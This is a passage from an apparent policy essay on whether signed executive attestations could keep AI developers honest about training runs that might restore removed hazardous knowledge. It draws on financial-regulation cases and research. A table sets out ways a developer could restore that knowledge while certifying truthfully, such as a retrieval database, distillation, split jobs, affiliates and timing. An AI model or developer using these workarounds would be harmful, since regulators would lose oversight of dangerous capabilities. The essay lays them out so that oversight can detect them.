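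The same pairing would suit removal documentation, because the head of training infrastructure knows how the run register works and the chief executive can make other departments cooperate. But a second signature adds little at a small company where one person holds both roles. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, written for insurance agents, explains that such a person must sign in both places. Firms must also keep the documents that support the filing for five years. That rule would be worth copying for training logs and checkpoints.

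A company that did not materially comply can file an acknowledgement of non-compliance instead. *Upcoming compliance certification*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, says that the company must identify every section of the regulation it failed to meet. The SEC's 2002 order gave executives a similar choice. A developer's officer could use the same option to report that the access log was off until March, so the list of runs before then might be incomplete. The drawback is that the company gives the regulator a list of its own violations and can still be punished for them.

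Cooley warns that a false certificate can be punished as well as the security failures behind it, and that the person who signed it could be personally liable. The department has penalized several companies partly over certificates it considered false. The broker National Securities agreed to pay $3 million in 2021. In 2022 the cruise line Carnival, which held state licences to sell insurance, agreed to pay $5 million, and the cryptocurrency arm of the trading app Robinhood $30 million.

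None of those three penalties fell on a person. The record so far suggests that if an executive signs a false certificate, the company will pay. The penalties also covered other failures, such as weak login security at Carnival and poor money-laundering checks at Robinhood, so we can't tell from them how large the penalty for a false certificate alone would be.

Another weakness of the New York certificate as a model is that executives certify that they "materially complied" with a long regulation, which is a legal conclusion about a whole programme. Two honest officers could disagree about whether a firm met that standard, and a firm could meet it while leaving one server unprotected. An attestation that a list contains every training run is narrower and easier to prove false.

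### Responsibility without a signature

The UK's Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016. It first applied to 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, then expanded to 546 insurers in December 2018 and about 48,000 other firms in December 2019, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *FOI0007615 response*. The FCA enforces it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and insurers.

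Regulators approve each senior manager before they start, and a written statement sets out what that manager is responsible for. Conduct rules apply to the manager personally. One requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the regulator's requirements. Another requires them to disclose any information the regulator would reasonably expect to be told, even if nobody has asked for it.

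The disclosure rule covers omissions directly. A US prosecutor who charges concealment must find a specific legal duty to disclose, as the lobbying case against David Safavian showed, whereas a British regulator can already rely on a general one. In the hypothetical case, an officer who knew about run A, the failed removal attempt, could break such a rule by keeping quiet about it, even if the removal order did not mention failed attempts. The duty is too vague to justify a prison sentence, but the usual sanctions for breaking a conduct rule are fines and bans from senior jobs.

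### Jes Staley and the letter he didn't sign

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. He had run the private bank at JPMorgan, where the financier Jeffrey Epstein was a client. After Epstein was arrested on sex-trafficking charges in July 2019, newspapers reported on his connection to Staley, and the FCA asked Barclays for written assurance that the bank had looked into it.

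*Staley v FCA* (2025), the Upper Tribunal's ruling on Staley's challenge to his punishment, describes how Barclays produced its answer to the FCA. The general counsel, Bob Hoyt, first drafted a letter from Staley to the chairman, Nigel Higgins, for Barclays to pass on. One early draft said that Staley and Epstein had become "professionally fairly close". A colleague deleted the sentence before Staley saw it, apparently because she thought it irrelevant to the FCA's question. Staley's lawyers then advised that Higgins send a shorter letter instead.

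On 4 October Higgins read a draft to an FCA official in a six-minute phone call, and neither man took notes. The tribunal found that the official asked for words to the effect that Staley and Epstein were not close, and Hoyt added them. Two days later Hoyt emailed the draft to Staley and said Barclays wanted to be sure he felt "the language is fair and accurate", and Staley approved it.

The letter Higgins sent on 8 October said that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015".

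A month later JPMorgan told the FCA that it had found documents about Staley and Epstein. The FCA compelled the bank to hand over more than 1,200 emails, in which Staley called Epstein one of his "deepest" friends. The two men had stayed in touch until late October 2015, about a month before Staley started at Barclays, and had discussed his candidacy for the job. Epstein later exchanged messages with Staley's daughter in which she passed on her father's answers, the last in February 2017.

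The FCA alleged recklessness, which is easier to prove than dishonesty. Staley argued that the letter was only meant to answer whether he had known of Epstein's crimes, that others had drafted it, and that "contact" meant meeting in person. The Upper Tribunal rejected these arguments in June 2025. It found that he knew both statements were inaccurate and that the FCA would rely on them. The statements were material because they had led the FCA to stop asking questions.

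Staley had broken three conduct rules, on integrity, openness with regulators and disclosure. The tribunal upheld a ban on his holding senior management posts in finance but cut the fine from £1,812,800 to £1,107,306.92. It excluded deferred shares that the FCA had counted as part of his income, because Barclays had cancelled them. The ban took effect with the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) on 23 July, after the deadline for seeking permission to appeal had passed.

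The regulator punished Staley, who knew the facts, although the letter went out under somebody else's name. Higgins and Hoyt had relied on what he told them. A regulator taking the same approach to removal documentation could punish a senior manager who confirms a log that a colleague signs. Hoyt's email worked much like a sub-certificate used to confirm specific wording, and it left the kind of dated record that would help prove what an officer knew about run A.

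Getting from the letter to the ban also took almost six years and a 12-day hearing, partly because nobody had written down what the FCA wanted to know. Disputes over the meaning of "close" and "contact" took up much of the case, and a dispute over "run" could do the same in a case about AI training.

The regime failed to deter Staley. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) notes that regulators had already fined him £642,430 in 2018 over his response to an anonymous letter about hiring at Barclays. He approved the misleading letter about a year later. The tribunal thought he had no reason at the time to expect JPMorgan's emails to come out. They came out because JPMorgan had its own copies and US authorities were investigating. By contrast, a developer that omits a training run on its own computers from a disclosure may be the only party with any record of it.

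### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's assurances

Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB's new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted to move the bank from computer systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, was to build and operate the platform with 85 subcontractors. TSB had no contracts with the subcontractors, and its board had heard in October 2017 that the bank couldn't fully assess the risks they posed.

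According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), SABIS asked its four most important subcontractors on 4 April 2018, in the last weeks before the move, to confirm that they were ready. Three replied by the next day, and SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable about the tests still outstanding. The fourth replied on 10 April. Most of these assurances came with caveats about unfinished work.

On 17 April, Abarca attested in writing to TSB's board that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received the executives' attestations in a 972-page memorandum, but the papers did not include SABIS's letter. TSB migrated its customers the following weekend. The data arrived safely, but online banking, telephone banking and branch systems failed. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and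 TSB took until December to resolve it.

The PRA found that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. SABIS's letter partly expressed good intentions and expectations, but he needed to know which checks it had completed. He didn't find out whether SABIS had questioned its subcontractors' assurances, and he didn't ask for an updated letter before signing his own attestation. He also hadn't made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller moves went wrong.

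The PRA did not find that Abarca was dishonest or reckless. It set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. The PRA and FCA had already fined TSB £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England's announcement of Abarca's penalty.

Abarca's case is the closest real example of an executive punished for relying on someone else's assurance about a technical project, although his attestation went to his own board rather than to a regulator. An officer who accepted a contractor's written assurance that "we expect to have reported all our runs" would be making much the same mistake. The officer could instead ask for the contractor's job records, compare them with the log of model transfers, and get a new confirmation on the day of signing. If these checks found no unreported runs, the officer would have a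 good defence even if run C were discovered later.

Unlike section 1001, the reasonable-steps standard, like the similar one in the Online Safety Act, gives the officer a reason to investigate. It would also apply to run B if the officer had never asked the team lead for a list of jobs.

The case against this standard is that regulators judge the steps with hindsight. Abarca had helped persuade TSB to postpone the move planned for November 2017 and had presented a detailed checklist of evidence to the board, and consultants had produced more than 40 reports. If the new platform had worked, the PRA would probably never have examined whether he relied too much on a two-week-old letter. An AI officer could fairly ask the regulator to say in advance which steps are enough.

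The TSB failure was also obvious within hours, because customers couldn't reach their money. A fine-tuning job that restores hazardous knowledge causes no such disruption, so a regulator would seldom have a similar reason to investigate the officer's conduct.

### How many managers have British regulators punished?

The FCA has sanctioned few senior managers, though the published counts differ in period and method. Its response to a freedom-of-information request covering the years to 2020 reported one fine on a senior manager. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* describes a later request by the consultancy Bovill, which found 64 investigations and only one enforcement action. Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* reports that 20 of 24 closed investigations ended without formal action and two led to sanctions.

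In the most recent of these counts, the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) found that the FCA had acted in only two senior-manager cases since 2022 and had closed at least 28 without action. The FCA opened 12 new cases in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in the part of 2024 that the firm covered.

These figures leave out the PRA, which fined Abarca, and they predate the end of Staley's second case. With the PRA included, the total up to 2024 was probably a handful, in a regime that covers nearly 50,000 firms. That is too few to make a fine a likely consequence of carelessness. But managers may fear the investigation itself, which can last for years and leave them without a livelihood even if it ends without a penalty. They also need the regulator's approval for their next senior job, which gives it leverage that US securities regulators lack over most chief executives.

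The UK government now wants the regime to cost firms less. Its review began in December 2022, and the regulators published their final rules for the first phase on 22 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). Most of the changes took effect two days later. The changes listed in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) include those to criminal-record checks, statements of responsibilities, references and the conduct rules.

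The larger changes need legislation. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the government and regulators aim to halve the regime's overall burden while keeping "robust individual accountability". The government announced a bill in May 2026. According to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026), the bill is expected to remove the Certification Regime, including its annual recertification requirement, from primary legislation. Under the Certification Regime, firms certify that certain employees below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. It does not involve attesting to documents.

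The reform is therefore more a reason to limit paperwork than to abandon personal responsibility. A regulator that wants someone to answer for removal documentation needs one or two named people at each developer, and could choose not to require annual certificates for everyone else.

### Did Australian bankers become more careful?

Australia offers some evidence on whether managers changed their behaviour. Its Banking Executive Accountability Regime began in July 2018 for large banks and a year later for smaller ones. Banks had to assign specific responsibilities to named senior executives, defer part of their bonuses, and cut the bonus of any executive who failed in their duties. In slides on the research, Sheedy says one aim was to stop executives "hiding behind ignorance and group decision making processes".

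Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews of accountable executives and people who reported to them at 15 organisations. They found that executives felt more accountable under the regime and that this made them more diligent. The executives relied more on slow, deliberate "system 2" thinking and less on quick intuition. Earlier laboratory experiments similarly found that people took more care when they expected to justify their decisions.

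The result is relevant to run B, because an executive who asks how the list of runs was put together is more likely to find the team that never reported one. It also suggests that naming managers can help without frequent punishment, since executives seem to have changed their habits once their names were attached to particular duties, before regulators had much of an enforcement record under the regime.

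But the study can't separate the regime's effects from those of other events at the time. A public inquiry into banking misconduct ran through 2018 and reported in early 2019, with executives questioned on live television. That alone could have made Australian bankers more careful. The study had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime. People who work in risk management may also favor a law that makes their work more important.

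*Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021), which covers the regime's early years, concludes that the regime is working "for now". APRA, the Australian banking regulator, says the regime made individual accountability clearer, but it was assessing a law it administers. Australia replaced the regime with a broader one in 2024.

The interviews can support the claim that executives checked more, but they did not test whether banks became more willing to tell the regulator what those checks found. Willingness to report is what matters for an officer who already knows about run A.

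## Did certification make financial reports more truthful?

Nobody has directly measured whether certified reports are more truthful, because researchers can't see the true figures behind a dishonest report. They have instead used indirect signs, testing whether investors trusted reports more once an executive had sworn to them and whether reports published after 2002 contain fewer statistical traces of manipulation. Reports seem to have improved, at least for a time, but there is little evidence that certification was the reason.

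### How investors reacted to the first oaths

The SEC's order of June 2002 made hundreds of large companies certify their accounts on known dates, most of them within about two weeks. If investors had marked down a company's shares because they doubted its accounts, a sworn statement that removed some of the doubt should have raised the price that day. To test this, researchers calculate an abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that the general market doesn't explain:

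$$\text{abnormal return} = R_{\text{share}} - (a + b \, R_{\text{market}})$$

Here *R* is the day's return, and *a* and *b* describe how the share usually moved with the market before the event. If the market rises 1% and the share normally moves in step with it, a 1.5% rise in the share is an abnormal return of 0.5%.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 companies and found no market reaction either to those that certified or to those that missed the deadline. Haslem, quoted by Yeager (2007) in *FSU researcher*, said the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". That is plausible, because every company that failed to certify was already in bankruptcy or in well-publicized accounting trouble.

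That detail about the non-certifiers comes from Hirtle (2005), *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, which did find a reaction among banks. All 40 bank holding companies in the study certified, and their shares gained between 0.85% and 1% in total across the day each bank certified and 31 July, when the first two did so. The gains were larger at banks that outsiders would find harder to assess, such as those whose credit ratings differed between agencies. The 25 next-largest banks, which the order did not cover, gained nothing on those dates.

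The comparison with uncovered banks is this study's best feature because it suggests that the rise in share prices on 31 July was not a reaction to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. President Bush had signed the Act on 30 July, but it also applied to the smaller, uncovered banks, and their shares did not rise.

Hirtle's result is still fragile because it depends heavily on one day's trading. On the certification days alone, the average gain was only 0.2% to 0.3% and was not statistically significant. The larger figure comes from adding 31 July, on the reasonable theory that investors who saw two banks certify guessed that the rest would follow.

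*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found gains across certifying companies, not just banks. Gains were larger at companies that were under investigation, recorded revenue aggressively or used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. The gap between the prices at which dealers bought and sold the shares also narrowed, which usually means that traders are less worried about trading with someone better informed.

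A fourth study measured the size of price movements but not their direction. Griffin (2003) told the SEC that research with David Lont had found unusually large movements around the order, the passage of the Act and the first certificates. This shows that investors were paying attention, but not that they trusted the accounts more. Griffin thought investors were uncertain about what certification would cost. Griffin and Lont also criticized an early version of the study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, partly because it had included the days being studied in its estimate of normal price movements, which makes an effect harder to detect.

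*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan 2014), a review of more than 120 papers on the Act, concludes that the studies of certification use methods too different to reconcile. The pattern is still consistent with the idea that a sworn statement matters most where outsiders have the least information. That would be encouraging for removal documentation, because a regulator can see even less of a developer's training runs than an investor can of a bank's loans.

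But a rise in the share price shows only that investors trusted the accounts more. Most of the reports covered by the first oaths had been published months earlier, so signing could only have made them more accurate if it prompted the company to correct them. Researchers had to examine later accounts for evidence that executives changed what they reported.

### Two ways to find $2 million

Suppose a company has promised investors a profit of $10 million but is on track for $8 million. Its managers can close the gap in two ways.

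The first is to change an estimate. Customers owe the company $50 million, and it expects never to collect 6% of that, or $3 million. If the managers lower the estimate to 2%, the expected loss falls to $1 million and profit rises by $2 million, although no money has moved. Accountants call the difference between profit and the cash a business brings in "accruals", so this is accrual manipulation. The increase in profit tends to reverse, because the company must record the loss later if the customers don't pay.

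The second way, which researchers call real manipulation, is to change the business itself. The company's factory has fixed costs of $10 million. If it makes 100,000 machines, each is assigned $100 of those costs, but if it makes 125,000, each is assigned only $80. The company still sells 100,000, so it deducts $8 million from this year's profit instead of $10 million. The other $2 million is included in the recorded value of the 25,000 unsold machines. A company can also meet a target by cutting research or advertising, or by offering discounts so that customers buy in December instead of January.

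Real manipulation usually harms the company more, but an auditor has less to object to, because the factory did make the machines. An executive could normally certify those accounts without lying. In a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 80% of executives said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target.

### Did managers switch from one to the other?

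Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, examined 8,157 US companies outside finance from 1987 to 2005. Nobody can observe accrual manipulation directly, so they estimated how large each company's accruals should have been, given its size, its growth and how much equipment it owned:

$$\frac{\text{accruals}}{\text{assets}} = k_1\frac{1}{\text{assets}} + k_2\frac{\text{change in revenue}}{\text{assets}} + k_3\frac{\text{equipment}}{\text{assets}} + \text{unexplained part}$$

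The study fitted the *k* values separately for each industry and year. Researchers call the unexplained part of accruals "discretionary accruals" because a large unexplained part suggests that managers used their discretion. To detect real manipulation, the study similarly looked for companies whose cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending were unusual for their level of sales.

Discretionary accruals rose steadily from 1987, jumped in 2000 and 2001, and fell after the Act. Most of the fall came from accruals that inflated profits. Meanwhile, signs of real manipulation increased. Companies that had only just met a profit target, the group most likely to have manipulated their earnings, showed the same shift. The study suggests that managers switched methods because real manipulation is harder to detect. Criminologists use the term displacement for cases where a rule stops one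 kind of misconduct and people switch to a similar kind that it doesn't cover.

These measurements are open to doubt. Cohen and colleagues looked up the accounts of 12 companies with very high discretionary accruals. More than half had large write-offs or restructuring charges, and the others had mergers or rapid growth, all of which may have been legitimate. Their combined measure of real manipulation was also above its long-run trend in 2000 and 2001, before certification began, which doesn't fully fit the idea that the Act caused a switch to real manipulation.

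Later work has weakened the finding further. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the analysis with different samples and definitions. Their results support many of the original conclusions, but the time trends depended on some design choices. Companies' tendency to substitute one method for the other was also weaker after the Act. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, which covers 1996 to 2018, conflicts more sharply with the original finding. It reports that real manipulation fell after the new rules and stayed lower, while accrual manipulation fell at first and then returned to its old level.

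That last study implies that the improvement in accruals was temporary and managers never switched to real manipulation, whereas Cohen and colleagues' findings imply that the improvement was partly an illusion because managers did switch. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* supports the second account and adds that the increase in real manipulation reduced the value of companies, which investors were slow to notice. Neither account gives much reason to hope that signatures produce lasting honesty.

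*Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) had a more favourable result. It found that companies reported lower discretionary accruals after the Act and recorded losses more quickly than gains, which accountants call conservatism. This makes sense as a response to personal liability, because executives are much more likely to be sued for overstating profits than for understating them.

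Conservative accounts aren't necessarily more accurate, though. A company that records every possible loss immediately and delays recording its gains looks worse off than it is. A nervous officer could similarly fill a list of training runs with every crashed job and every test. The list would be complete, but the regulator would have to find the one important run among thousands of trivial ones.

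### What else changed in 2002

None of these studies can separate the effect of the signature from the effects of everything else that happened at about the same time. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a new regulator for auditors, stopped audit firms from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited, and gave independent directors control over hiring the auditor. Stock exchanges tightened their own rules. Enron and WorldCom had collapsed, as had their auditor, Arthur Andersen, and executives had watched the arrests of former colleagues on television.

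Some of these changes probably mattered more than the certificates. Coates and Srinivasan report that about half of the 1,233 small audit firms with public clients stopped auditing public companies after the Act, and that the firms that left had done poorer work. They also cite research in which auditors' share of all detected corporate frauds rose from 6% to 24%. A tougher auditor might well have led an executive to report more carefully even without a certification requirement.

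Researchers usually deal with this kind of problem by comparing the affected companies with similar ones that the rule didn't affect. But certification applied to nearly every public company in the United States within weeks, so there were almost no unaffected companies to use for comparison.

The exception within the Act is section 404, which covers reports on internal controls. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million did not have to comply at first, so researchers could compare companies just above and just below that threshold. Coates and Srinivasan describe a study by Peter Iliev, which found that companies above the threshold reported more cautiously in 2004. That is fairly good evidence that the control reports, or the auditors' checks on them, changed what companies reported. The comparison doesn't test the effect of certificates, because executives on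 both sides of the threshold had to sign them.

### Better comparisons from other countries

A more useful comparison comes from India, where a 2013 law required executives to certify annual accounts but not quarterly results, according to *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?* (Shette and Kuntluru, 2025). The study could therefore compare certified and uncertified reports from the same companies.

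They looked for managers who nudge profits past a round number. A manager with a profit of 1.97 million rupees may be tempted to find another 40,000 and report 2.01 million. If many managers do this, too many profits will have a zero as their second digit and too few will have a nine. Benford's law, a regularity in many collections of numbers, gives the share to expect for each second digit *d*:

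$$P(d) = \sum_{k=1}^{9} \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{10k + d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, the second digit of a number should be zero about 12.0% of the time and nine about 8.5% of the time. In the two years before the certification law, the annual profits of 4,128 companies departed significantly from the expected frequencies. In the two years after it, they no longer did. Quarterly profits showed no improvement.

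This is probably the best evidence that certification makes accounts more truthful, but it isn't strong. The same law tightened the rules for auditors, whose main job is to check annual accounts, so stricter audits could explain the difference between annual and quarterly results. The test also detects only small adjustments near round numbers, so a company that invented half of its revenue could pass.

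Another study, *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014), looked at companies that could choose whether to certify. It found that companies whose executives volunteered a certificate were less likely to inflate their profits. The obvious explanation is that honest executives are more willing to sign, in which case the signature would identify honest companies without making anyone more honest. A regulator could still invite developers to attest to their lists of training runs before the law required it, which would give it a reason to look first at those that declined.

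For a time, Canadian companies disclosed weaknesses in their financial controls with no external audit of the disclosures and, according to *Direct and Indirect Effects of Internal Control Weaknesses on Accrual Quality* (Lu, Richardson and Salterio, 2011), "no direct management certification". Lu and colleagues still judged the disclosures credible. So companies sometimes report their own failings truthfully even when no executive has personally certified the report. However, these disclosures would not have shown which companies kept quiet about their weaknesses, and detecting that kind of silence is the whole problem when an AI developer omits a training run.

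### When the auditor has to sign

Rules on audit partners come closer to isolating the effect of a signature. In Britain, audit reports used to carry only the firm's name, even though one partner had led the work. For financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008, British law required that partner to sign in their own name. The partner was already responsible for the audit, so the main change was that their name became public.

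Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies' accounts before and after the signature requirement took effect. In the first year, discretionary accruals fell and fewer companies only just reached a profit threshold. Auditors also stated reservations about the accounts in more of their reports. Audit fees rose, perhaps because partners did more work or charged for the extra risk.

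The first year of signatures overlapped with the financial crisis, which gave auditors other reasons to be careful. Carcello and Li therefore also compared the British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, and the results still generally favoured the signature. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (Liu, 2017) found that analysts following British companies also became better informed, partly because of better audits.

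The United States considered requiring audit partners to sign in their own names but adopted a weaker rule. Since 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner on a publicly searchable form. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) used several comparison groups in *What's in a Name?* and found no clear improvement in audit quality from the US rule. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, a separate US study, describes earlier findings from other countries as mixed.

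Signing may work better than naming because only signing requires the person to do something. But the American partners may have had less room for improvement, since they had been subject to inspections by the audit regulator for more than a decade. They also knew that the regulator could already find out who had led an audit.

Even the British result may not carry over to AI executives. Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* quotes Carcello and Li's explanation that greater accountability may lead a partner and their team to do more work. A partner can order more checks the same week. The head of an AI company who signs a list of runs can order more checks only if the company has kept records to check. The head of training infrastructure, who controls those records, is closer to the audit partner's position.

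### The experiments on signing first

For several years, regulators could also cite what looked like direct evidence about signatures and honesty. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-Reports in Comparison to Signing at the End* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) proposed that people lie less if they sign a form before filling it in. The paper argued that by the time people reach a signature at the bottom, they have already lied and found a way to excuse it.

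The paper reported two laboratory experiments and one field experiment. In the first laboratory experiment, people solved puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a form like a tax return. Of those who signed at the top, 37% overstated their results, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In the field experiment, a US car insurer asked customers for their current mileage, which could affect their premiums. Those who signed first reported about 2,400 more miles of driving per car, apparently because they were more honest.

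Government agencies began moving signature boxes. It was an attractive idea, because it cost almost nothing.

The original team and two other researchers then tried to repeat the result. *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported five experiments based on the same idea, with 4,559 participants, and a close repetition of the first laboratory experiment, with 1,235. Signing first made no difference in any of them. The paper also reported that the two groups in the insurance data differed by about 15,000 miles per car in their earlier odometer readings, taken before anyone had signed. A difference that large should almost never happen if the insurer had assigned thousands of customers at random.

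In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Real drivers' yearly mileages cluster around a typical figure, with a few very high values. In this dataset, every distance from zero to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and no car had gone further. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month. In 2023 Data Colada also reported signs of tampering in the first laboratory experiment. The two researchers who had handled those datasets deny fabricating data.

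Given the failed replications, there is no good reason to think that putting an attestation at the top of removal documentation would make it more truthful. Those studies mainly tested where people sign, so they do not show that signatures are useless. The participants also had only a few dollars at stake, no lawyer, and no risk of prosecution. An executive who has discussed an attestation at length with counsel is unlikely to be swayed by its position on the page.

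### What displacement would look like in training records

Cohen and colleagues' finding is disputed, but an AI developer could easily do what they describe. A developer that wants to restore removed knowledge without lying can look for a method that the definition of a reportable run doesn't cover. The table gives some ways around even the broad definition suggested earlier, which covers every run on the affected model and its descendants. In each case, the officer could truthfully sign that the list contains every run the order covers.

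| What the developer does | Why it isn't on the list | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the removed material in a database that the model searches before answering | No parameters change | Testing the whole product as customers use it |
| Trains a new model on answers that the old one gave before the removal | The new model isn't a copy or descendant of the old one | Records of where training data came from |
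| Splits a job into parts, if the order exempts small runs | Each part is below the threshold | An unusual number of jobs just under the threshold |
| Has an affiliate do the training, if the order names only the developer | The affiliate has no duty to report | A log of every transfer of the model |
| Trains the model the day after the list closes | The run falls outside the reporting period | Comparing the model in service with the last listed copy |

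The database is the closest equivalent to making 25,000 unwanted machines. Every statement in the removal documentation is accurate, and the model has lost the knowledge, but customers can still get the answers. The database is a clumsier solution than fine-tuning, just as overproduction is a clumsier way to raise profits than changing an estimate. This helps the regulator, because engineers can find and delete a database much more reliably than they can remove knowledge from a model's parameters.

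Displacement might show up in a developer's totals before anyone found a particular case. Suppose a company registers 8.9 million processor-hours of training in the month before attestations begin and 7.9 million in the month after, while the hours it labels as evaluation and other work rise from 4.1 million to 5.1 million. Staff may have relabelled training jobs, or the company may have gained customers. The regulator could use these figures, like discretionary accruals, to decide where to ask questions, but they would not prove that anyone had misreported.

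The regulator could also widen the definition to cover any change that affects what users can learn from the product about the removed subject. That would include the database and the new model. But companies adjust their products constantly, so an officer could no longer be sure which changes to list, and it would be harder to prove that an omission was knowing.

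## Would the threat deter an executive from leaving out a run?

The threat of prosecution could deter an officer from hiding a run they know about, if discovery is likely enough, but it gives them almost no reason to look for runs they don't know about. Both conclusions follow from the standard economic model of crime, which also helps compare other kinds of liability.

### The officer's calculation

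The model comes from the economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that people who break the law have much the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. They commit an offence if they expect to do better than they would by spending their time on something else. The value they expect from the offence is

$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y)$$

Here *Y* is what the offender gains, *p* the chance of conviction, *f* the punishment, and *U* the value the offender puts on each outcome. Becker measures every punishment in money, so a prison term counts as lost earnings plus the value of lost freedom.

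A court can convict an officer over a false attestation only if several things happen in turn. For an officer who is neutral about risk, the threat works if

$$d \times k \times s \times L > G$$

where *d* is the chance that the regulator discovers the missing run, *k* is the chance that prosecutors can then prove the officer knew about it, and *s* is the chance that punishment follows. *L* is the officer's loss if it does, and *G* is the gain from leaving the run out.

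Deterrence depends on what the officer personally stands to gain. A developer might earn $50 million by putting a model back into service a month early, while the officer gets only a larger bonus. Deterrence also depends on how likely the officer thinks they are to be caught, so good detection won't deter an officer who doesn't know about it.

### Does the chance of being caught matter more than the sentence?

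In the formula, doubling the chance of discovery has the same effect as doubling the loss, but real offenders seem to care more about discovery. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, concludes that the chance of being caught deters far more than even very harsh punishment, and that lengthening already long sentences has a very modest effect at best. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) also ranks the perceived certainty of punishment first, but reports that researchers consider deterrence a costly way to get small gains in compliance.

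Becker's model can explain this pattern only if offenders like risk. Someone who dislikes risk should fear a 1% chance of losing $10 million more than a 10% chance of losing $1 million, although both cost $100,000 on average. If executives are more averse to risk than burglars, long sentences might deter them more effectively. NIJ's summary isn't enough to settle that, because it mostly concerns ordinary crime.

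Research on companies gives some support to the idea that detection matters most. Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, cite a finding that frequent Coast Guard inspections prevented more spills than severe penalties did. They also asked managers whether they would break environmental law in invented scenarios. Managers were less likely to say they would when legal sanctions were credible, or when people who mattered to them at work might find out. A developer could use this second effect by showing its engineers the list of runs before the officer signs.

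The broadest evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. Neither laws nor punishments by themselves had a significant effect on companies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, reduced offending by companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals.

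The same four researchers had been less hopeful two years earlier. Their review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), found few significant effects of punishment, and a consistent effect of regulatory policy only on individuals. Less rigorous studies were more likely to report that deterrence worked. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site rates corporate crime deterrence strategies "Ineffective" based on the review's results for companies.

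An evidence map from the research organisation 3ie gives the 2014 review a "high" confidence rating but gives the 2016 review, the source of the encouraging result about combinations, a "low" one. Braithwaite (2016), a leading scholar of regulation, welcomed the later review in a reply, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, but acknowledged the limits of the studies behind it.

Neither review examined executive attestations separately. Their findings suggest that a signature backed only by the threat of a long prison sentence would probably do little to deter an executive from leaving out a run, and that regular inspections of the developer's training records would make deterrence more likely.

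Some managers may never weigh the risk of punishment. *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies* found through interviews that managers generally don't think about deterrence when they face ethical choices at work. They thought of legal penalties when considering embezzlement or bribery, but not when considering offences committed for the company. Leaving a run off a log is usually done for the company, but having to sign for the log personally might make the omission feel more like embezzlement or bribery.

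Huo and Sooy's *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations* describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. It put 369 people into groups of three, each with a manager, a coworker and an investor. A rule required the manager to pay all of the firm's profit to the investor, but only managers who kept more than 20% risked an audit and a fine. In some groups only the manager could be fined, and in others both the manager and the coworker could be.

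When only the manager was at risk, more managers obeyed the rule in full and fewer kept just the 20% they could get away with. The number who broke the rule outright did not change. If executives behave the same way, personal liability might persuade an officer to list a borderline job that a lawyer could have justified leaving off the log, but it would not stop an officer who had decided to hide run A, the failed removal attempt. The participants were playing for small sums, though, and none risked prison.

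### How many omissions would come to light?

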